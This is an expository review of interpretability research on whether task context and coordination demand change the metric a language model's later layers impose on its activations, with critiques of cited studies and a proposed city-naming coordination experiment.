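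A movement can look like a metric change because G depends on the activation. If the activation in context A moves from (0, 0) to (2, 0), the model assigns 98% probability to one gender and G becomes diag(0.07, 0.25), even though the later layers haven't changed. An investigator therefore has to compare G at the same activation to detect a metric change. The metric also has to come from the model's predictions, because a precision matrix estimated separately for each task changes whenever the activations move apart or closer together, and so can't distinguish the three cases.

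### Dates under different questions

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts that give dates for three people, as in "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", and end with an incomplete sentence to be completed with one of the names. Depending on the task, the right name is that of the person whose date is earliest, falls in a given season, or fits a given temperature.

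Their method tests how well the activations fit a proposed shape. To test for a circle, it places the dates around a circle that represents the year and uses the straight-line distances between them as the ideal distances. It then finds a matrix W that maps the activations into three dimensions so that their distances match the ideal ones as closely as possible, and measures the mismatch, called stress, on held-out prompts. The researchers compared seven shapes, including lines, semicircles and clusters.

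At the last token of the prompt, the activations in Llama 3.2 3B fitted a circle when the question was about order and clusters when it was about season or temperature. Clusters also fitted best for the season question in the other models, which ranged from 2 to 70 billion parameters. In the three models without instruction tuning, the negative logarithm of the stress (higher is better) was 2.1 to 3.1 for the order question and 6.8 to 8.4 for the season question. In a separate test on durations, shuffling the labels lowered the score from 2.2–2.6 to about 0.5, so the method doesn't find a good fit in all data.

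These results show that the best-fitting shape depends on the question, but they are weaker evidence that the dates rearrange. Under the cluster hypothesis, all points with different labels are equally far apart. Hundreds of dates can't be arranged that way in three dimensions, so the good fit for the season question must use much coarser labels than dates. A circle of dates could still exist in other directions of the same activations. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models often build several valid representations at once. To test directly whether the dates rearrange, one could label the season prompts by date, apply the W fitted on the order prompts, and check whether the circle is still there.

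The method produces a metric of a sort, since the squared distance between x and y after the projection is (x − y)'W'W(x − y). But the researchers fit W separately to each task's labels, so a difference in W'W between tasks doesn't mean that the model responds differently to the same step.

They also added noise to the activation of the date itself. At the first layer, noise in as few as two of the directions found by the method reduced accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses those directions, but the result would be the same if the dates formed some other shape within them.

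### Longer contexts and learned grids

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, varied the context instead of the question. They followed the activations from one token to the next within a layer of Gemma-2-27B and measured the angle between successive steps. They defined straightening as the average angle at the first layer minus the average angle at a later one. In 600 passages from stories, straightening was greatest in layers 15 to 25, and shuffling the words reduced it.

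In their main experiment, the researchers assigned 36 common words to the nodes of a 6-by-6 grid and showed the model a random walk of up to 1,024 words. They measured the path over a new five-word walk. With a long context, the model gave higher logits to words that were neighbours on the grid, and the path was 0.75 standard deviations straighter and occupied fewer dimensions than with a short context. Showing the model the same five-word walk once near the start of the context made no difference to straightness, so copying is an unlikely explanation.

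In a harder version, each of 16 hidden nodes produced one of four related words at random. The path again became straighter, by 1.16 standard deviations. It straightened by 0.6 standard deviations when the test walk used word pairs the researchers had withheld from the context, which suggests that the model had learned something about the hidden nodes as well as particular word pairs.

With question-and-answer prompts, however, more context didn't always straighten the path, even when it helped the model with the task. When the prompt included more examples of countries and their capitals, the path became straighter over the fixed text between question and answer, but not over the answer. On riddles, the path over the answer became less straight by one standard deviation after eight examples.

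Straightening is a change in Euclidean angles, so it doesn't show whether G changes. Positive straightening also doesn't mean that the path is close to straight. If successive activations were independent random points in a high-dimensional space, the angle between steps would be about 120 degrees, and any correlation between neighbouring tokens would reduce it.

The grid comparison also confounds learning with position, because the test walk comes within the first 64 tokens in the short condition and up to a thousand tokens later in the long one. Hosseini and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between straightening and the logits of grid neighbours, but it is calculated from five context lengths, and two quantities that both rise with length will correlate. Learning and position could be separated by putting the same test walk after an equally long walk on a grid with the words rearranged.

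The sheets that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to learned grids are more direct evidence of rearrangement. Ordinary words have no natural places on a grid, so their arrangement must come from the prompt.

### Tasks that move activations without rearranging them

A model can change its predictions completely without rearranging its activations relative to one another. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences generated from hidden tables, each giving the probability of every possible next token given the current one. Each table is a task that the model has to infer from the sequence. After a long enough context, an activation in the middle of the network is approximately the sum of an overall mean, a vector for the task and a vector for the current token.

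If this sum holds, changing the task adds the same vector to every token's activation, so the differences between tokens stay the same. Later layers then use both vectors to find the right row of the right table. With less context, the task part is a weighted average of the task vectors, with weights that approximate each task's probability given the sequence so far.

The description fails for tables that the model had not seen in training, for which Yan and colleagues found that the model used directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. It also fails for sequences that contain a long string of balanced brackets scattered among random tokens, because the last few tokens don't contain enough information about the earlier brackets.

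Larger language models show a similar mix of movement and stability. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) recorded activations for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order, and whether a number is odd or prime. They used five sentences per task and tested BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen trained further on mathematics.

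Procrustes analysis rotates, shifts and uniformly rescales one set of points to match another as closely as possible. The average mismatch between the arrangements for different tasks was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when the numbers were shuffled. This is good evidence that the numbers keep a broadly similar arrangement across tasks, because these transformations can't change relative distances.

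Shuffling the numbers tests only whether the two arrangements are unrelated. They are clearly related, but they may not be exactly the same. To find out whether the task changes the arrangement at all, one would have to compare the mismatch between tasks with the mismatch between two sets of sentences for the same task. If the mismatch within a task were 0.002, a mismatch of 0.010 between tasks would be evidence that the task changes the arrangement.

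Hu and colleagues also conclude that tasks occupy different subspaces, but that linear maps can largely convert one into another. In the mathematical Qwen model, the leading principal components of one task typically explained less than 20% of the variance in another. Canonical correlation analysis looks for the linear combinations of two datasets that correlate most strongly. The average correlations were mostly 0.80 to 0.90, but lower for the odd-number and prime-number tasks.

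Both figures need a baseline. The low overlap could come from differences between sentences, because the analysis used individual activations rather than an average for each number. The high correlations could partly come from the small sample, since nine numbers and five sentences give only 45 activations per task. If the analysis kept 20 components from each of two unrelated sets of 45 activations, the average squared correlation would still be about 0.45.

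A linear map plus a shift can take any nine points that span eight dimensions exactly onto any other nine, so finding such a map between the nine averages gives no information about their arrangement. A better test would be to fit the map on seven of the numbers and use it to predict the activations for the other two.

### How context moves individual words

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026), by the same researchers, covers a much larger vocabulary. They placed each of about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in five others that drew attention to, for example, the word's category or its sensory properties. A word's displacement is its activation in one of these five sentences minus its activation in the neutral one. If a sentence only shifted the whole vocabulary, without changing the words' positions relative to one another,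 every word would have the same displacement in that sentence.

The displacements varied considerably, and the largest principal component explained only 7 to 15% of their variance, so Hu and colleagues conclude that no single direction dominates. However, principal component analysis normally subtracts the average displacement first, so it can miss a large shift that the words share. Hu and colleagues also report the average squared angle between a word's displacement and the central direction, which ranged from 0.43 to 0.75 squared radians. This corresponds to a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees, while random directions in a space this large would be about 90 degrees apart.

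The common shift therefore accounts for roughly 40 to 60% of a typical displacement's squared length, which makes the result easier to reconcile with the task vectors of Yan and colleagues. A context moves the vocabulary in a common direction, but individual words deviate from it, which rearranges them somewhat. These deviations are partly systematic, since abstract words deviated more than concrete ones did.

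In this study, the researchers used similarities between displacements in Qwen2.5-7B to predict the displacements of held-out words in Llama, Ministral and Gemma models. The predictions were much more accurate than those made with shuffled similarities. This shows that different models rearrange words in related ways when the context changes, but it doesn't show that a single model's geometry stays the same across tasks or contexts.

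### A metric that changes with the task

*RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, by Pellegrino and Chadwick, is the only study here that computes how a metric changes with the task. It uses recurrent networks, which update a single state vector as inputs arrive. One network was trained on two noisy inputs and a cue that indicates which input matters. At the end of each trial, it has to output whether the cued input is positive or negative.

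They pulled back the Euclidean metric on the network's states to the space of inputs. Let A be the Jacobian of the state with respect to the two inputs. A starts at zero, because the inputs have had no effect yet, and follows its own differential equation as the state evolves. At any time, the metric on the inputs is A'A.

Early in the trial, equal changes in the two inputs had about the same length. By the end, a change in whichever input the cue made irrelevant was much shorter. A change in the relevant input was longest near zero, where the correct answer switches. The same pair of inputs therefore has a different metric under each cue.

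Measuring distance between states matters because a network could keep the irrelevant input in its state and ignore it when producing the output. A metric based on the output would not detect this, since the irrelevant input would have almost no length in any network that solved the task. The distances between states rule out this possibility for the trained network.

In a second task, the network had to remember two angles and repeat them in order after a delay. Two angles define a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and the network's states during the delay formed one. The metric stayed stable during the delay. While the network reported one angle, a given change in the other corresponded to a shorter distance in activation space than before.

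Pellegrino and Chadwick also calculated the torus's intrinsic curvature and found both positive and negative regions. Finding curvature is a substantive result because a torus can be completely flat in four or more dimensions. Finding both signs is not additional evidence, since the total curvature of any torus is zero and a curved torus must therefore have both.

These results show that training can produce a metric that depends on the task, but a transformer may behave differently. The recurrent networks had at most a few inputs, and the metric was defined on those inputs. Testing for a metric change in the sense used for transformers would require setting the network to the same state under both cues and comparing how it responds to small changes in that state.

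### Differences between architectures

A result from one model may not carry over to another. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) compared Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B on ordered quantities such as the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code and the size of numbers. They averaged the activations for each value and calculated the distances between the averages, then did the same after applying each attention head's query matrix. Their twist score is one minus the correlation between the two sets of distances, so it is zero when a head preserves the arrangement up to scale.

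| Quantity | Highest twist, Gemma-2-2B | Highest twist, Gemma-2-9B | Highest twist, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.131 |
| Indentation | 0.214 | 0.331 | 0.803 |
| Size of numbers | 0.210 | 0.288 | 0.724 |

A probe could read the indentation level with about 94% accuracy in all three models, so models with equal probe accuracy can still differ in geometry. In Qwen, the heads with high twist for indentation still kept the levels in order, but the heads with high twist for number size did not keep the sizes in order.

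Qwen has more attention heads than either Gemma model, which makes a high maximum more likely by chance. But the ratio of the maximum to the average was similar in all three, so Qwen's average was higher too. Bassi and Tomar suggest that Qwen's rotary position encoding might explain the difference, but this seems unlikely because Gemma 2 also uses it.

A more basic problem is that the twist score uses Euclidean distances between queries. Rewriting the weights can change these distances without changing any attention score. Measuring the difference between two queries by its effect on attention scores, as Yao and colleagues do for keys, would avoid this. The comparison across tasks is also limited because each task uses different items. Bracket depth and indentation differ in their tokens as well as in what the model has to do with them.

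### A distance between two metrics

To say how much G changes, we need a distance between matrices that doesn't depend on the coordinates. The affine-invariant distance between G₁ and G₂ is

d(G₁, G₂) = √(Σ (log μᵢ)²),

where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of G₁⁻¹G₂. Each one is the factor by which the squared length of a step along the corresponding eigenvector changes when we replace G₁ with G₂. The distance is zero only if the two matrices are equal. If we change coordinates with an invertible matrix A, both matrices change from G to A'GA and the eigenvalues stay the same.

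For the metrics diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4), the eigenvalues are 1/4 and 4. Their logarithms are −1.39 and 1.39, so the distance is 1.96. Doubling a two-dimensional metric gives two eigenvalues of 2 and a distance of 0.98, even though the relative lengths of steps in different directions haven't changed.

We can separate differences in scale from differences in shape by dividing each matrix by the dth root of its determinant, where d is the number of dimensions. Both matrices then have determinant 1, so the distance between them measures only the difference in shape. The square of the original distance equals the square of this shape distance plus the square of a scale distance, which is |log(det G₂/det G₁)|/√d.

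| Pair of metrics | Total distance | Scale | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4) | 1.96 | 0 | 1.96 |
| Any 2-by-2 metric and its double | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| diag(4, 1) and diag(2, 8) | 2.19 | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| H when three tokens are equally likely, and when "friend" has 0.98 | 4.27 | 4.20 | 0.76 |
| H when "friend" has 0.01 and the others are equal, and when "father" has 0.01 and the others are equal | 4.58 | 0 | 4.58 |

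The last two rows use the softmax metric for "friend", "father" and "mother". In the fourth row, the model has only become more confident, and normalising the determinant removes most of the difference. In the last row, both predictions have the same entropy, but the model is undecided between a different pair of words in each. Matching entropy therefore prevents some, but not all, false differences between tasks.

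A simple way to deal with the rest is to use the same H for both tasks, by averaging the two H matrices and combining the average with each task's own Jacobian. Any remaining difference comes from the layers in between.

The logarithm makes the distance very sensitive to directions that hardly affect the prediction. Reducing a direction's squared length from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 adds 5.3 to the squared distance, more than replacing diag(4, 1) with diag(1, 4) does. If one of the lengths is exactly zero, the distance is infinite. Since G in language models has many eigenvalues close to zero, an investigator should restrict both matrices to a small set of directions chosen in advance, such as the differences between the average activations for the concepts. The investigator could also add the same small multiple of a pooled precision matrix to both matrices. Unlike adding the identity, this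 keeps the distance independent of the coordinates.

The distance only makes sense for two matrices on the same space. It can't compare a layer of Gemma with a layer of Qwen, because their coordinates have no natural correspondence. For different models, one can compare quantities such as the eigenvalues of ΣG, where Σ is the covariance of the activations.

### Comparing two tasks

A fair comparison uses the same items in both tasks, such as the same dates followed by different questions. Each item should be at the same position in prompts of the same length, because attention covers more tokens in a longer prompt, which can make the prediction less sensitive to any one of them. The investigator should also match the entropy of the predictions, then check the result with a common H.

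Each task needs several wordings. Otherwise, a difference in geometry between "Who came first?" and "Who was born in spring?" could come from their wording rather than the task. For each wording, the investigator computes G for every item, normalises the determinants and averages the matrices, then averages the results over all the wordings of the task.

Sampling error makes the distance between two estimated metrics greater than zero even if the task has no effect, and this distance can be large when the metric is a precision matrix. In 64 dimensions, two covariance matrices estimated from separate sets of 1,000 independent samples of the same distribution would be about 3 apart. With 10,000 samples each, they would be about 0.9 apart. To get a baseline for the distance between tasks, the investigator should split the wordings of each task into halves and measure the distance between the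 halves, using the same number of prompts for both distances.

A permutation test can then estimate how often a difference this large would arise by chance. The test pools the wordings from both tasks, divides them at random into two groups of the original size, and recalculates the distance between the group averages. With five wordings per task, there are 126 distinct splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. With three per task, there are only ten, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1 and no result can be significant at the usual 5% level.

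Shuffling thousands of individual prompts would give much smaller p-values, but it would treat prompts with the same wording as independent evidence about the task. The same design works for tasks with a partner if the two conditions differ only in whether the model has to match the partner's choice.

To test for rearrangement, the investigator can use the same wordings, baseline and permutation test, but compare the distances between concepts instead of the matrices G. The investigator must measure those distances with the same fixed metric in both tasks, because if each task has its own, the distances can change even when no activation has moved.

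### One activation in two contexts

A difference in average G between two tasks could still come from movement rather than a change in the metric, because the tasks usually produce different activations. An investigator can test for a metric change directly by placing the same activation in both contexts and comparing the two G matrices.

The date prompts of Tiblias and colleagues make this easy. In these models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so if the question comes after the date, the date's activation is the same under every question. The investigator can compute G at the date token, using the prediction of the name at the end of the prompt as the readout, and then change only the question. Both contexts produce this activation without artificial intervention.

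If the question changes the metric, steps that move a date from one season to another should be relatively longer under the season question, and steps that change who came first should be relatively longer under the order question. The test should use an early layer. Tiblias and colleagues found that noise at the date token had less effect in later layers, probably because other tokens had already copied the information. In those layers, G at the date token could be close to zero under both questions.

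The test is harder when the context comes before the word, because the word then has different activations, h₁ in context A and h₂ in context B. The investigator can compute G at both activations in each context by substituting one activation for the other, which gives four matrices. The distance between G at h₁ in the two contexts measures the metric change, and the distance between G at h₁ and at h₂ within one context measures the effect of movement. Comparing each context only at its own activation would mix these two effects. In the example with "king" and "queen", the metric change at (0, 0) is 1.96, while moving from (0, 0) to (2, 0) within context A gives 2.65.

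The transplanted activation must also be natural in its new context. If context B never produces anything like h₁, the later layers may respond in ways unrelated to the task. One check is whether h₁ is no farther from context B's activations than held-out activations from B are, using Mahalanobis distance in a subspace small enough to estimate that distance reliably. A second check is whether the activations in the next few layers and the final prediction also stay within their normal range. The first check isn't enough alone, because h₁ and the rest of the context can each be normal while their combination is not.

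If the low overlap that Hu and colleagues found between number tasks is real, many transplanted activations will fail these checks. The investigator could then use only pairs of contexts whose activations overlap, or put the task instruction after the word, as in the date prompts.

Two controls would make a positive result more convincing. The first transplants the activation between two wordings of the same task, which should change G less than transplanting it between tasks does. The second repeats the test after the last attention layer, using the next-token prediction at the same position as the readout. No information from other tokens can enter after that point, so the two matrices must be equal apart from rounding error, and any larger difference means the code has a bug.

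## Measuring whether coordination between agents changes the geometry

Tasks can also differ in how much the best choice depends on what another agent does. If a model earns points only when it names the same city as a partner it can't talk to, it has to consider which city the partner will name. The methods for comparing tasks apply here too.

### What counts as coordination

Coordination demand is how much an agent's success in a task depends on matching its choice to another agent's. An investigator can set it by choosing the payoffs. The table lists three sets of rules for awarding points in a task where a model names a city.

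| Version | Points if both name the same city | Points if they name different cities | Gain from matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No partner | 5 for any city | 5 for any city | 0 |
| Partner's choice doesn't matter | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Matching rewarded | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If there are two cities and the partner picks one at random, the expected payoff is 5 in every version.

Many games fall between these extremes. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a stag hunt in which two players get 4 points each for hunting stag together and 2 each for hunting hare together. A player who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare alone gets 3. Matching the partner's choice therefore gains a player 1 point if the partner hunts stag and 2 if the partner hunts hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner's choice also affects the payoff, but defecting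 gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does. A player gains nothing from predicting the partner's choice, so the coordination demand is zero.

Coordination demand is separate from difficulty, since a hard sum requires no coordination and agreeing on "heads" may be easy. It is also separate from social subject matter, since a question about where two friends met is social but its answer doesn't depend on another agent's choice. The second row of the table separates coordination demand from the mere presence of a partner.

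"Coordination" can also mean combining constraints inside one model, as in finding a word that names an animal and rhymes with "cat". That is an ordinary task demand, and the methods in the previous section apply to it.

### One model playing games

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that estimates a metric on activation space while varying coordination demand. One may exist elsewhere, but the closest published studies measure other things.

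The closest work records one model's activations while it plays a game. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, gave four open-weight models all 144 games in which two players each have two actions and rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4. Eighteen of these games have two equilibria (outcomes where neither player can do better by changing only their own action), so the players have to settle on one. GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, coordinated in 44 to 56% of pairings, and the other three models in 17 to 33%. If reaching either equilibrium counts, two players choosing at random would succeed half the time. The three weaker models mostly chose the action with the higher expected payoff against a random opponent. This may explain their low scores, because two players who each aim for their own preferred equilibrium often reach neither.

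Ferraz and colleagues fitted one direction in activation space to the incentive (how much a game's recommended action gains against a random opponent) and another to the model's choice. In the three weaker models, the angle between the two directions was smaller than in a comparison with shuffled games, but only in later layers. This angle is Euclidean and calculated over all the games together, so it gives neither a matrix G nor a comparison between high and low coordination demand. Analyzing the 18 coordination games separately wouldn't isolate the effect of coordination demand, because they also differ from the other games in payoffs and difficulty.

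Linear probes on the last layer detected the model's own incentive but not the opponent's. A model that doesn't encode its opponent's incentive may be insensitive to coordination demand. However, the last layer is poorly suited to testing this, because the model may already have used the information in earlier layers.

A second study, *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026), showed a model the same 126 video-game levels under different prompts, such as one asking for an action and another for reasoning. It compared the activations with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs and ignores shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling. The prompts changed this arrangement as well as the average activation. The previous section calls this rearrangement, and it is not evidence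 of a metric change. No prompt varied the reward for matching a partner.

### Similarity and coupling between models

Most multi-agent studies compare one model's activations with another's. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, calculated CKA for all 276 pairings of 23 open-weight models, including each model with itself. The pairs then played four games. In the first, one player chooses a secret word and gives a one-word hint, and the other guesses the word. In the other three, the players contribute to a shared pot, divide a dollar, or each try to name two thirds of the average of their two numbers.

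More similar pairs did better in all four games. With similarity measured on Wikipedia text, a rise from 0 to 1 predicted 88% more correct guesses, earnings that were 35% higher from the pot and 30% higher from the dollar, and a 4.5% higher score in the number game. The observed similarities ranged from 0.11 to 0.92. Across the games, similarity remained the strongest predictor after Potter and colleagues controlled for whether the models were identical, whether they shared a family or a tokenizer, and how much they differed in size.

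These scores can't show an effect of coordination demand on geometry, because Potter and colleagues calculated them from texts unrelated to the games, so a pair of models has the same score whichever game it plays. The games also mix coordination with cooperation. In the pot game, each dollar contributed returns only 65 cents to the contributor, so a player earns the most in a single round by contributing nothing, whatever the partner does. A single round therefore requires no coordination. I would also be cautious about what the similarity score measures, since the lowest score belongs to two Gemma 3 models that differ mainly in size. Linear CKA gives the most weight to high-variance directions, so a few extreme coordinates could produce such a result.

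In *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured activations in 21 pairs of models as they role-played 450 social scenarios, including negotiations and everyday encounters. For each turn, they used an affine map to predict one model's activations from its partner's. They defined synchrony as the accuracy of these predictions on held-out conversations. Synchrony fell when one model read the dialogue without taking part, and when the partner's activations came from a later turn.

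Synchrony correlated with the pair's rated social performance at 0.88 for pairs of Mistral models, 0.99 for pairs of Llama models and 0.89 for mixed pairs. The Mistral and Llama correlations each come from only six pairs. After Zhang and colleagues controlled for the ability to follow instructions, the Llama correlation fell to 0.27, which weakens their conclusion that synchrony reflects social ability in particular. They also leave open whether synchrony causes good performance.

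Synchrony measures how well an affine map predicts one model's activations from another's. The map can stretch any direction by any factor, so the score doesn't measure how far either model's activations move. Two models could be perfectly synchronised even if a given change in the conversation moved one model's activations ten times as far as the other's.

Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, is even further from a metric. It stays the same under any invertible transformation of either variable, including ones that change every distance. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026) used it to find groups among 12 small neural networks, each rewarded for choosing the same action as the rest of its group. In four of five runs, the division that minimized mutual information between the parts kept all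 three groups intact.

This experiment does reward networks for matching, but the networks in a group also received the same target as input, so their hidden states would share information even if they had never learned to coordinate. In the negative control, Berg and colleagues trained networks separately to copy a fixed rule for each group, and networks in the same group then agreed 98.4% of the time. When their inputs were independent, mutual information was almost the same within groups as between them (a ratio of 1.01). With shared inputs, mutual information again distinguished the groups, although the networks had never interacted. The main experiment therefore needs the same control for shared inputs.

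In their language-model test, Berg and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B descriptions of two teams and treated its activations at four people's names as four agents. The method recovered the teams in all five runs. The test involved no interaction between models, but the result is evidence that one model encodes who belongs with whom in a text.

### The dimension of what models write

Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, ran 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five models proposed short labels for online comments and revised them after seeing summaries of each other's messages. A separate model turned each label into a vector. Parfenova and colleagues then estimated the intrinsic dimension of these vectors, meaning the number of independent directions in which they vary locally. (*Tracing Coordination Dynamics in Multi-Turn LLM Discussions*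 appears to describe the same discussions, so it isn't independent evidence.)

| Group size | Dimension at the start | Dimension at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Two models | 13.55 | 13.11 |
| Three models | 7.94 | 0.64 |
| Five models | 7.66 | 0.42 |

A smooth curve has dimension 1, so the final values for the larger groups are suspiciously low. The estimate uses the ratio of each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. If two labels are almost identical, the nearest distance is close to zero and the ratio is very large, which pushes the estimated dimension towards zero. The models often finished with the same wording, so much of the fall may come from near-duplicate labels.

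The vectors are also another model's representations of the text written in the discussion, not the activations of the models that wrote it. Even a reliable estimate of dimension would give only the number of directions, not the length of a step along any of them. Attributing the fall to interaction would also require a control in which a single model revises its own label for the same number of rounds.

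### Designing the missing experiment

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) provide a template for the prompts. They gave more than 20 models the same multiple-choice questions under three instructions from earlier experiments with people: pick an answer, guess what a partner would choose, or coordinate with a partner. They scored each model group by the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. The models outscored people under "pick", but their lead narrowed under the other two instructions. Models often match without being asked to, so a high matching rate alone doesn't show that a model has responded to coordination demand.

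To measure the geometry, an investigator could write a prompt that lists four cities and gives two facts about them, "The most famous of the four is Paris" and "The one you secretly like best is Lyon". The prompt would end with one of the three versions of the payoff rule from the first table. When the model must match a partner, fame should matter more and the secret preference less, because only fame is common knowledge.

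Putting the rule last keeps the activations at "Paris" and "Lyon" identical in every version, as with the dates in the previous section, so a difference in G at those words can't be due to the activations having moved. The rest of the design would be as follows.

- **Model and readout.** The model should have open weights and answer immediately, because a written chain of reasoning would have to be part of the readout. The readout is the probabilities of the four cities at the answer position, rescaled to sum to one, with a common H for all versions.
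- **Position and layer.** The investigator computes G at the city name that ends each fact. A pilot with other cities identifies the layer where small steps at these tokens change the answer most, and the main experiment uses only that layer.
- **Directions.** The fame direction is the average difference between a city's activation at the end of the fame sentence and at the end of a neutral one of the same length. The preference direction is defined in the same way. Every city should appear in both roles, in shuffled order.
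- **Preregistered contrast.** The main quantity is the log of the squared length of the fame direction divided by that of the preference direction. The main contrast subtracts its value when the partner's choice doesn't matter from its value when matching is rewarded.

Suppose the squared lengths for fame and preference are 0.02 and 0.08 when the partner's choice doesn't matter, and 0.06 and 0.03 when matching is rewarded. The ratio of fame to preference rises from 0.25 to 2, so the contrast is log 8, or about 2.1. If the payoff rule only scaled the model's sensitivity to both facts by the same factor, the contrast would be zero. The same calculation for the first two versions measures the effect of having a partner at all.

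The noise baseline again comes from comparing wordings of the same rule. For the main contrast, the investigator could write eight pairs of payoff rules, with the two rules in each pair differing as little as possible, such as "You get 5 points whether or not your partner names the same city" and "You get 10 points only if your partner names the same city". Swapping the labels within pairs gives 256 possible arrangements, so the smallest one-sided p-value is about 0.004. A signed contrast averages to zero when the rule has no effect, whereas noise biases distances between estimated matrices upward. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) warns that information measures have a similar bias in small samples.

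The description of the partner must stay the same throughout. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a game in which one player can pay to reveal a hidden animal to the other or send a free but ambiguous signal. GPT-5.2 chose to reveal the animal about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when told that its partner was an identical copy. Renaming the signals or translating the game into German also changed some models' choices, although the payoffs were the same.

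The pilot should also confirm that the model's choices vary. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct defected on all 100 prisoner's dilemma prompts, so its choices had no variation to explain. The probabilities the model assigns to each answer are more informative here than its top answer, because they can shift while the top answer stays the same.

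### What each result would mean

| Fame-to-preference contrast at the city names | Activations at the answer position | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than the wording baseline | Any result | The metric changed |
| Close to zero | Differ more between rules than between wordings | The activations moved, without a detectable metric change |
| Close to zero | Differ no more between rules than between wordings | Evidence against both |

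"Close to zero" should mean that the confidence interval excludes an effect size set in advance, such as a doubling of the ratio. Otherwise, a small experiment could count as evidence against a metric change because it was too noisy to detect one. The last result can occur only if the rule barely affects the model's choices, since different answers require different activations at the answer position.

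A metric change would still not be specific to coordination. Three more versions would help narrow down the cause:

- A computer draws a city at random, and the model gets 10 points for naming it. This has the same uncertain payoff without another agent.
- The partner simply names a favourite city, and only the model gets points for matching. This requires prediction, but the partner isn't trying to coordinate.
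- The model has no partner and gets 10 points for naming the most famous city.

The third version is the most important. If it produces the same contrast as the matching rule, the metric changed because fame became relevant to the answer, and coordination is only one of many ways to make fame relevant. I think this is the most likely outcome, because a cue readily changed the metric in Pellegrino and Chadwick's recurrent networks.

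### Testing whether the change helps

A change in the metric could accompany coordination without improving it. Suppose the matching rule makes the model more sensitive to fame and raises its probability of naming Paris from 0.5 to 0.7, with Lyon taking the rest. If 80% of partners name Paris and 20% name Lyon, the chance of a match rises from 0.50 to 0.62. If the partners' shares are reversed, it falls to 0.38. Because the same change in geometry can raise or lower the chance of a match, the investigator needs actual answers from a fixed set of partners to tell whether it helps.

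Models also don't always use what they encode. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models often failed to turn their internal beliefs about a game into good choices. In Ferraz and colleagues' experiments, the strength of the encoded incentive reliably predicted choices, after accounting for the actual incentive, only in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5. The effect was about five percentage points per standard deviation. The untuned version made almost the same choices but didn't show this relationship.

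Training can produce activations that help agents coordinate. In *TOM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to generate, before acting, ten vectors that match its partner's hidden states. Its average score in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, rose from 94.7 to 106.7. When they trained it to write out the partner's reasoning instead, it scored 97.6. This is good evidence that the training helps, but the method changes the model's weights and measures the match with Euclidean cosines, so it doesn't test whether a change in the metric contributes to the improvement.

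In the city experiment, the investigator could take the attention weights on the city names from a run where the partner's choice doesn't matter and substitute them into a run that rewards matching. The two payoff rules would need the same number of tokens. As a control, the investigator would make the same substitution between two runs that word the matching rule differently.

If the replacement removes the contrast but the model matches its partners as often as before, the metric change isn't necessary for coordination. If the contrast and the match rate both fall, and neither falls in the control, the same attention weights contribute to both. This doesn't show that the metric change itself helps, because the replacement also changes what information reaches the answer. If the contrast doesn't fall, the metric change must arise elsewhere in the network, and the test can't show whether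 it matters for coordination.
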